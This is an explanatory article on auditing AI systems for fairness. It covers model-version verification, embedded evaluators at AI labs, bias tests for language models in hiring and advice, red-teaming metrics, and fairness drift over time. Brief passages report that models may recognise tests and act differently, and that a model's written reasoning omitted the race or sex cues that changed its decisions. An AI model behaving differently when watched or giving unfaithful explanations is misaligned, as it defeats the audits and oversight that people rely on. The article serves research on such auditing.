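The auditor should choose a random sample of live decisions to check after the system has made them. If 1% of decisions came from a different version than the one audited, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A sample that size may be enough to detect a mismatch between versions but far too small to measure fairness for a minority group.

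A cryptographic commitment fixes the model before the audit begins. The owner runs the model's file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and gives the string to the auditor. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and finding another file with the same string is practically impossible, so anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it is the original. But someone still has to see the file to check it, and the string doesn't show which file is running on the owner's servers.

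With a zero-knowledge proof, an auditor can verify a model's calculation without seeing its weights. The owner's software turns the calculation into a large set of equations and produces a proof that they all hold. The auditor can then confirm that the committed model produced a particular score from a particular application. The owner could also prove an aggregate result, such as an impact ratio of 0.85 on a fixed set of applications. If the owner attached a proof to every live decision, the auditor would know that the same model had made all of them.

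Producing a proof can take thousands of times more computing than running the model. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Proving every reply from a popular chatbot this way would be impractical. A typical hiring model is far smaller, so proofs for individual applicants are more realistic.

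Even a valid proof covers only the calculation. It doesn't show that the applications were real or typical, that the information in them was accurate, or that recruiters followed the scores. It also doesn't show that the owner chose a sensible measure, such as health needs rather than costs in the case of the health-risk software. For most audits, complete logs and random sampling will probably provide more assurance for the money.

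### Risks to owners and outside testers

Owners have reasons to restrict access. Documents may contain trade secrets, decision records contain personal data, and a competitor or criminal who obtained the weights could run the model without permission. Owners also benefit from exaggerating these risks. In 2021, while lobbying the EU, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

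Casper and colleagues propose several ways to protect a model's owner during an audit. An auditor could analyse the model through an interface while the weights stay on the owner's servers, perhaps after developing the tests on a mock version. Some analyses could still reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, so the owner would need a way to challenge particular requests. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, like those in financial auditing, could govern what auditors do with the information afterwards. They add that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

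These measures mainly protect models. Fairness audits more often need records about people. Running the auditor's calculations on the owner's computers and releasing only the totals would help protect those people's privacy, although totals for very small groups can still identify individuals.

Outside testers take legal risks. Websites often forbid fake accounts and automated data collection. Sandvig and other researchers challenged the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and in 2020 a federal court concluded that the Act does not make it a crime merely to breach a website's terms of service. A company can still sue for breach of contract or close a tester's accounts. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using data from volunteers to study political advertising.

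### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two leading AI developers began giving outside evaluators access to their offices and internal systems. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is a safety organisation that does this kind of work, and three of Casper's co-authors worked there in 2024.

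Anthropic began with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it cannot make everything public because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace.

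OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce accepts no payment.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
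|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |
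| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how far AI is speeding up its research | Whether models try to subvert human control | How well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception |

Auditors' right to publish has already proved limited. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

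Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report, but the company declined. In a letter of 4 December, Byrne (2026) asked again for a confidential copy. He accepted that there was a case for keeping trade secrets from the public, but not from a parliamentary committee. His distinction seems reasonable, since a committee can check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the evidence.

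OpenAI's programme offers less than the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

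The arrangements also differ in whom they serve. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz, who quotes OpenAI's description of it, thinks it looks much like contract work. That would make it closer to a second-party audit than a third-party one. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publicly report which access requests OpenAI refused.

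The subjects that the companies and evaluators have described do not include discrimination or accuracy across groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives its scope as model alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. An embedded evaluator could also test a model for bias, but this would not be an audit of the products that other companies build with it. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of AI agents that testing only the model can miss the effect of the software around it. For a hiring tool built on Claude or GPT, the applications, thresholds and recruiters' decisions would be in the employer's records, which evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI would not normally see.

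## How are language models tested for bias?

An employer can now set up a hiring tool without training a model, by sending each CV to a general language model such as Claude or GPT with instructions in plain English. If the model answers "interview" or "reject", an auditor can calculate selection rates and impact ratios as for any other tool. But language models mostly produce free text, such as a summary of a CV for a recruiter, and an auditor can't calculate a selection rate from summaries.

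Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* how an auditor could miss bias in such a summary. They had GPT-4o write 250 CVs for a social work job and gave each CV a typically White, Black, Asian and Hispanic name in turn. Five small language models then summarised the CVs. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, a common measure of how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in a new one. Each model scored almost equally well across the four groups, and Llama-2-7B scored highest overall, so an employer might well have chosen it.

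Next, another language model played the hiring manager. After reading Llama-2-7B's summaries, it selected White applicants at a 5% higher rate than Black or Hispanic applicants with identical CVs. The gap for Gemma-2-2B was under 2%. The bias shrank when the summariser could not see the names, even though the simulated manager still could, so the summaries were probably the main cause. In one pair of summaries from a third model, "John Harris" got 1,009 characters and an interview, while "Diego Hernandez" got 733 characters and no interview, although ROUGE rated his summary higher. Comparing the length and tone of the summaries would have revealed more than ROUGE did. A human manager might have decided differently, and the paper presents the experiment only as an illustration.

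One model also serves many purposes, so a fair result on CV summaries is weak evidence that its medical advice is fair. Small changes in wording can alter the result too. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, describes a request to ChatGPT for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of teaching and engineering projects depended on whether the user had a male or female name. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request.

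### Identical CVs with different names

The correspondence audit is the easiest method to adapt to language models, because the auditor controls everything in the application. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early one in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request and used the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview.

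Researchers first asked GPT-3.5 to rate each real applicant from 1 to 5 and calculated impact ratios. The direction of the racial gap depended on the score used as the cutoff. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to score 5, White applicants were more likely to score at least 4, and the groups were about equally likely to score at least 3. These estimates were imprecise, and the applicants may also have differed in ability.

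The researchers then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and similar details. They submitted the applications to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. On average, the models rated women moderately higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

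This design measures how much the altered details change a decision. It provides good evidence of different treatment but can miss disparate impact. A tool that deletes names before scoring would pass, even if it marked people down for attending a women's college. The result predicts harm in use fairly well if the auditor tests the employer's own model and instructions on the kind of applications the employer receives. Later studies have shown that testing the same model with other instructions provides much weaker evidence.

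### What recent correspondence audits found

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on real US job advertisements. Each model decided whether to offer telephone interviews to 24,024 pairs of applicants. The applicants in each pair differed only in having a distinctively White or Black name. Most pairs received the same answer for both applicants, but GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. That difference of 510 pairs is a gap in selection rates of 2.12 percentage points. Human employers showed almost the same gap in an earlier field experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications, contacting applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often.

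| Model | White rate minus Black rate (points) | Men's rate minus women's rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gaps below 0.4 points were not significant after a correction for the number of models tested. The largest gap in favour of Black applicants, 3.01 points, came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. No model released since 2023 significantly favoured White or male applicants. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well first reversed the old bias and then began to remove it. They may be right, but the evidence for a reversal depends heavily on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023 in the panel.

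The prompts in this audit also lacked detail, giving the model the employer's name, job title, location and date but no job description. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested the effect of adding detail. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the models showed almost no bias. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points, and the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11. These figures are averages over four warnings against discrimination. The largest average gap in the study was 12 points, but the gap reached 15 with some combinations of model, context and warning. Whenever context produced a gap, it favoured Black over White applicants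 and women over men.

Meta's description included phrases about diversity, but removing them made little difference. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These results would be hard to predict from the simple test.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks checked 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or sex. The model never mentioned race or sex in its written reasoning. An auditor therefore learns very little about bias from finding nothing objectionable in a tool's explanations.

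The researchers had more success by changing the models' internal calculations. They compared a model's average internal activity on texts about Black and White people, which gave them a direction associated with race, and did the same for sex. While the model read a CV, they shifted its activity to the midpoint along each direction. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in the open models they tested. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer using a closed commercial model could not apply it.

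Other studies found bias in favour of men. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 real job advertisements and asked several mid-sized open models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for an interview. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. They recommended women more often in occupations that already employ many women.

The result can also depend on whether the auditor asks about hiring or pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same CV, and rated women as more qualified. But they recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar recommended for a man.

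*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) also found a pay gap. Five mostly older models estimated salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions with the same education and work history. On average, every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. However, the researchers had described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". When they used the same descriptions for both sexes on 300 CVs, the name, title and pronouns still raised men's estimates in some models, and accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap where the effect was detectable. The rest came from the descriptions. Men's and women's real CVs may well differ in this way, but a model that gives higher estimates for decisiveness has a different fault from one that gives higher estimates for a male name.

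### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from testing models with different training, such as a small open model and a recent commercial one. The task also matters. If a model must choose between two equally qualified people, it can base its choice only on their sex and the job advertisement, so stereotypes about the job may determine the result, whereas a model that judges one CV at a time can accept both people.

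Researchers also signal race and sex in different ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four signals: a first name, African American English, a previous conversation and an explicit label such as "Black male". The researchers sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. For each request, they measured how much the answer differed from the one the model gave without the signal.

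These changes were almost identical for Black and White users when the type of signal was the same (a correlation of about 0.98), but less similar for users of the same race when the type of signal differed (about 0.66). The type of signal therefore affected the answers more than race did. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals produced more favourable answers for Black users and others produced less favourable ones. Two researchers who chose different signals could honestly report opposite results about racial bias in the same model.

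For simple yes-or-no screening, evidence since 2024 mostly suggests either no gap or a small one favouring women and Black applicants. The evidence on pay suggests a gap that disadvantages women. Neither pattern is reliable enough for an employer to skip testing its own tool, especially since a paragraph about company culture can widen the gap by several points.

### Questions about stereotypes

Many developers test for bias with a fixed set of questions, because it is quick and lets them compare models. The best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. An item might mention a girl and a boy and ask which is better at maths. In some versions the text gives the answer, and in others the correct answer is that it can't be known from the text. The score measures how far the model's answers lean towards the stereotype, from −1 to 1, where 0 is neutral.

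*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the BBQ bias benchmark. The researchers presented the answer choices in 11 formats, such as letters, numbers or bullet points, asked for the answer either before or after the reasoning, and ran each of the 22 combinations five times. For a typical model and topic, the format explained 55% of the variation in scores when the text gave the answer, and 61% when it did not. In several categories, changing the format could move a model from one end of the ranking to the other.

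These percentages compare the effect of format with random variation between runs, not with differences between models. The paper also reports that one model's most biased score (0.122) was 57 times its least biased (−0.002), but dividing almost any score by a number so close to zero gives a large ratio.

*BiAxisBias* (2026) found more stability than Tang's team did. Asking a question in five equivalent wordings changed at least one answer in 17.1% of 1,600 cases. But models also change their answers when someone repeats the same question. Over three attempts, answers changed in 10.5% of cases when the wording varied and in 6.3% when it didn't. The ranking of the eight models stayed mostly the same. Tang's team looked at individual categories and *BiAxisBias* at overall scores, which probably explains much of the contrast. An auditor who switches to a different set of questions may still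 get a different ranking. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used methods ranked the same models differently.

A model can also score well on a bias test because it gives almost everything the same rating. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), models rated places on qualities such as intelligence, on a scale from 0 to 9.9. GPT-6 Luna had a bias score near zero because nearly all its ratings were close to 5, but it still tended to rate places with higher infant mortality slightly lower on intelligence. Reversing the scale raised its refusals on intelligence from 10% to 61% in one setting, so a small change of format can also affect how much evidence an auditor gets.

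Stereotype questions seem to predict harm in use poorly. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) scored seven models on three tests of stereotypes about gender and occupation, then had them write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. The model that was least biased on the stereotype tests was also least biased on the writing tasks no more often than chance. Results from the different writing tasks did not agree much with each other either. Seven models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but an auditor would need a much stronger one to use stereotype questions in place of a test of the actual use.

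### Comparing answers to real users

Eloundou and colleagues used real ChatGPT conversations rather than invented questions. They had the model answer the same first message again under different user names. A second language model compared the answers and judged whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. Because answers also vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the cases in which the difference ran opposite to the stereotype.

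The study found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers, and no significant difference in quality. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2%, while the other models' rates stayed below 1% on every task. Human raters largely agreed with the judging model about gender but less so about race, so the results on race are less certain.

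This design measures how a chatbot treats its own users, and it predicts behaviour in ordinary use better than a question set because the requests are real. Real requests also help because recent models often recognise tests, so a model might treat obviously matched CVs more carefully than real ones. A bias audit should therefore use realistic material and check its results against live decisions. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) found that test-like wording changed how one open model answered, although it did not study bias.

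Swapping the name in a message doesn't change its style or topic, which may also differ between real groups of users. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) instead placed real people's conversations before questions about salary, medicine, law, government benefits and politics. Any difference in the answers between groups must have been caused by something in the conversations.

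That study found differences between groups, but mostly reported their direction, not their size. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with three newer open models and another set of conversations. The largest significant gaps between groups were $571 in recommended salary and 4.9 percentage points on yes-or-no questions, or about 2.5 questions in 50. Individual conversations could change the recommended salary by as much as $20,000, and their topic predicted the answers much better than the user's age or sex did.

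These results make bias against whole groups look less serious, but they still give reason to doubt the advice, because a salary recommendation should not depend on whether the user had earlier discussed travel. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures directly, because the conversations are private. The public collections contain conversations that paid or recruited participants had for research, often on set topics, so they only partly represent ordinary use.

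### Trying to provoke biased output

In red teaming, a method with roots in security, people or programs try to make a system fail. To test for bias, they try to get a chatbot to produce offensive statements about a group. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work.

Zollo and colleagues tested whether the rate of offensive answers depends on which model writes the questions. They had seven language models each write 1,000 hostile questions with a blank for the name of a group, filled in the blank with "women", and put the questions to four chatbots. A classifier scored the answers for toxicity. Overall, Llama 3 8B was clearly the most likely of the four to give offensive answers, but on the questions written by Mistral-7B, it appeared to be the fairest. A company could therefore test its chatbot with questions from several models and report only the most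 flattering result.

In another of the paper's case studies, the researchers put ordinary questions and answers about maths or health before an attack targeting gay people, to imitate a longer conversation. Gemma-2-9B seemed less biased than Gemma-2-2B when the attack came alone, but more biased when it followed the other questions. A further case study tested Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator that lets users adjust how closely it sticks to familiar images. At the lowest setting, pictures of White, Black, Asian and Latina women had similar scores for sexual content. At higher settings, only the score for Latina women rose sharply, which an audit at the lowest setting would have missed.

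The models in these experiments were small and are now old, so the particular rankings no longer matter much. Later work has confirmed the general problem, mostly in tests for harmful output other than bias. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can compare attack success rates only if the rates accurately measure the same thing. Some studies count an attack as successful if any of many attempts works, and others allow one attempt. An attack that works 2% of the time will succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 64% of the time, so the two kinds of rate are not comparable.

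The choice of judge can also change how models rank. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 answers from two models. OpenAI's moderation tool put the success rate at 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Another judge put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, though that difference was not significant after correction. A human rater found no real difference, with rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. Six of the eight judges also put the models within a percentage point of each other, but researchers who use only one judge can't tell whether they picked a bad one.

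Red teaming shows what a determined user can get a model to produce. It does not measure how often ordinary users see such output, or whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than men. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also cites warnings that small tests have wide margins of error. If 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. Auditors can use red teaming to find faults to investigate, but it is a poor basis for ranking models by fairness.

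### Political even-handedness

Some tests check for political bias rather than bias against groups of people. These tests matter commercially in the United States, where an executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts.

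OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests that autumn. OpenAI's test uses questions on 100 topics, each worded in several ways with slants from liberal to conservative, and checks the answers for signs of bias such as one-sided coverage or opinions presented as the model's own. Anthropic's uses pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as arguments for each party's health policy, and compares the quality of the answers. Each company uses one of its own models for most of the grading, and that model might share the slant it is meant to detect. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy when one side of a dispute has better evidence, so a buyer who demands both will sometimes have to decide which matters more.

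Varying the slant of a question does not test whether a model adjusts its political answers to the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues report that a 2025 study of real conversations found that older users got more conservative answers to the same political questions. Their own tests also found small but significant differences between user groups on political questions.

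## How long does an audit result stay true?

An audit result describes a system during the period when the auditor collected the data. It can stop being true even if nobody changes the model. Suppose a hiring tool selects 60% of applicants in group A. In group B, it selects 60% of those with recent work experience and 30% of those without. At the time of the audit, 80% of group B's applicants have recent experience. A year later, after the employer starts advertising on a different website, only 50% do, and group B's overall selection rate has fallen from 54% to 45%.

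| | At the audit | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Group B with and without recent experience | 80% and 20% | 50% and 50% |
| Group A's selection rate | 60% | 60% |
| Group B's selection rate | 54% | 45% |
| Impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The tool passed the four-fifths rule at the audit and now fails it, although it would still make the same decision about any given applicant. It began to fail once more than 40% of group B's applicants lacked recent experience. The employer could easily miss this because, if the two groups are the same size, the tool's overall selection rate has only fallen from 57% to 52.5%.

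### What can change after an audit

Distribution shift is a change in the data a system receives, or in how those data relate to the outcome. The example above was the first kind, because only the mix of applicants changed. The second kind is often called concept drift. Suppose the model scores applicants higher for experience with a particular program, and the employer then stops using that program. The model keeps recommending the same people, so the impact ratio stays the same, but more of the recommendations are wrong. If most applicants with that experience are men, the false positive rate rises mainly for men.

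A system's decisions can also change the data later used to judge it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes this feedback loop in hospitals, where an alert is supposed to lead to treatment that prevents the predicted harm. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, so its positive predictive value is 40%. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of those cases, the records will show a predictive value of only 20%, which makes the model look less accurate than it is. If doctors respond faster to alerts about white patients than to those about Black patients, the recorded predictive value will fall further for white patients, and an auditor would find a gap that the model did not cause.

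This problem affects some measures more than others. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) considers what happens when a model changes who gets treated, but the same kinds of people keep arriving and the treatment works as well as before. In that case, error rates and predictive values can change, while selection rates stay the same because they don't depend on outcomes. A system that met statistical parity before launch will therefore still meet it, but one that had equal error rates may no longer have them.

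The owner may also retrain the model on newer data. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers repeatedly trained the same type of model, with the same settings, to predict long-term unemployment. Overall performance held steady across versions, but the gap between groups' predictions grew and exaggerated the real difference between the groups. If the tool runs on another company's language model, that company can replace the model too, sometimes without telling the employer.

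### House values in Cook County

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, taxes each home in proportion to an assessed value that it updates every three years. The county has tended to assess cheaper homes too high relative to their sale prices, so their owners pay more than their share. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) measured how this disparity changed while the assessed values stayed fixed.

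Liu's estimates imply that in the southern suburbs in 2017, a home that sold for twice as much as another had an assessment about 27% lower as a share of its price. Before the next reassessment, in 2020, the difference had shrunk to about 23%, although the county had not changed any assessed values. Prices had risen faster in the cheaper neighbourhoods. Between 2017 and 2022, they nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth.

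The county then introduced a machine-learning model in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. The model removed about half of the disparity in Chicago but had no detectable effect in the southern suburbs. Rising prices had already corrected part of the problem there. In 2023, prices stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, so the new assessments, which reflected the earlier rises, were too high in those neighbourhoods. An auditor's view of the model would therefore have depended on which area they examined.

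The Chicago estimate is somewhat uncertain, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.08 in Liu's two preferred tests. The early change in the south is easier to interpret because assessments were frozen, so only a change in prices or in the mix of homes sold could have caused it.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to US hospitals, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The best-known outside test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis but raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

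The study also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, and the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the model had drifted. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and had dated its onset from when a doctor intervened. The researchers used a stricter definition and left out scores that came after doctors had acted. One of them said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had measured something less useful.

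The pandemic brought a clearer change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. The study did not check whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so their remaining patients were sicker and may have needed more alerts.

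Results differed between places as well as over time. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first version, covering 11 sites. The average AUC was 0.65, and individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same patients, across 227,091 visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. Each health system had first adjusted the new version to its own past patients. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, and between 13% and 26% of the patients above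 it had sepsis. With differences this large, an audit at one hospital is weak evidence about another. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

The study checked fairness by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences in performance beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. However, it compared AUCs, which don't show whether a hospital's alert threshold misses more cases in one group than in another. The data also came from the period just after each launch, so they can't show whether the result lasted.

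Feedback may have made the new version look better than it was. The study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert could prompt them to do. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

### Fairness drift in clinical models

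Few studies have followed a clinical model's fairness over time. *KAISEN* (2026) applies a monitoring method to the gaps between patient groups, but presents this as an initial probe, not a validated tool. Davis, Dorn and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence in *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), which uses records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from the actual rates for patients overall, which happened two to six times per model.

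In the unchanged pneumonia model, accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients, which widened the gap between them. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. The accuracy gap between men and women widened in all three unchanged models. Recalibration brought it almost back to its original size for readmission and partway back for death, but made no difference for pneumonia.

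A gap between groups can shrink because the better-served group is now worse off. In the unchanged pneumonia model, calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap between them narrowed. An auditor who tracked only that gap would have reported an improvement, so auditors should report each group's results alongside the gap. Recalibration then helped men more than women and widened the gap again. Men made up 91% of the patients, so an update based on overall performance will mostly suit men.

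Davis and colleagues describe their study as exploratory, and they ran many comparisons. They tested the models on past records, so no doctor acted on the predictions. In a working hospital, feedback from treatment would make the changes harder to interpret. In 2022, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* had already raised the question of when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool. The veterans' data show that such changes happen, but not how large one should be before a hospital acts.

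### The same language models a year later

Hospitals and counties at least know when they have replaced a model, but a company that uses someone else's language model may not know when it has been replaced. To test what happens to an audit in this situation, Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated one three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests to models from five providers.

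Each model acted as an investor, reading a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, then deciding whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, pronouns and university. The names signalled sex and one of six origins, such as White American, French or Kurdish. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest a less prestigious university in one of the same three countries. Each model judged all 216 profiles 25 times per pitch.

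The first round, on 14 September 2025, covered four models. Only one was still available in the same way when Facchini returned exactly a year later.

| Model audited in 2025 | What happened to it | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | None for stable versions | 3.5 months |
| Mistral Large (2411) | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
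| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The host, Together AI, withdrew it from the service Facchini used on 14 May 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Unknown |
| GPT-4.1 | Still available, but OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |

GPT-4.1 had the same dated name and received identical prompts, but its pattern of bias had changed. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average, and a year later €12,966 more. To compare effects between models, Facchini divided the difference in average amounts by the standard deviation of the amounts, a measure called Cohen's d. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The elite effect fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and a 0.30 advantage for French names over White American ones disappeared.

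A joint test of nine such effects found a significant change (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 names, rather than the thousands of answers, as the sample. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite effect was 0.38, so the change over the year was probably more than random variation, though it is hard to be sure from one repeat.

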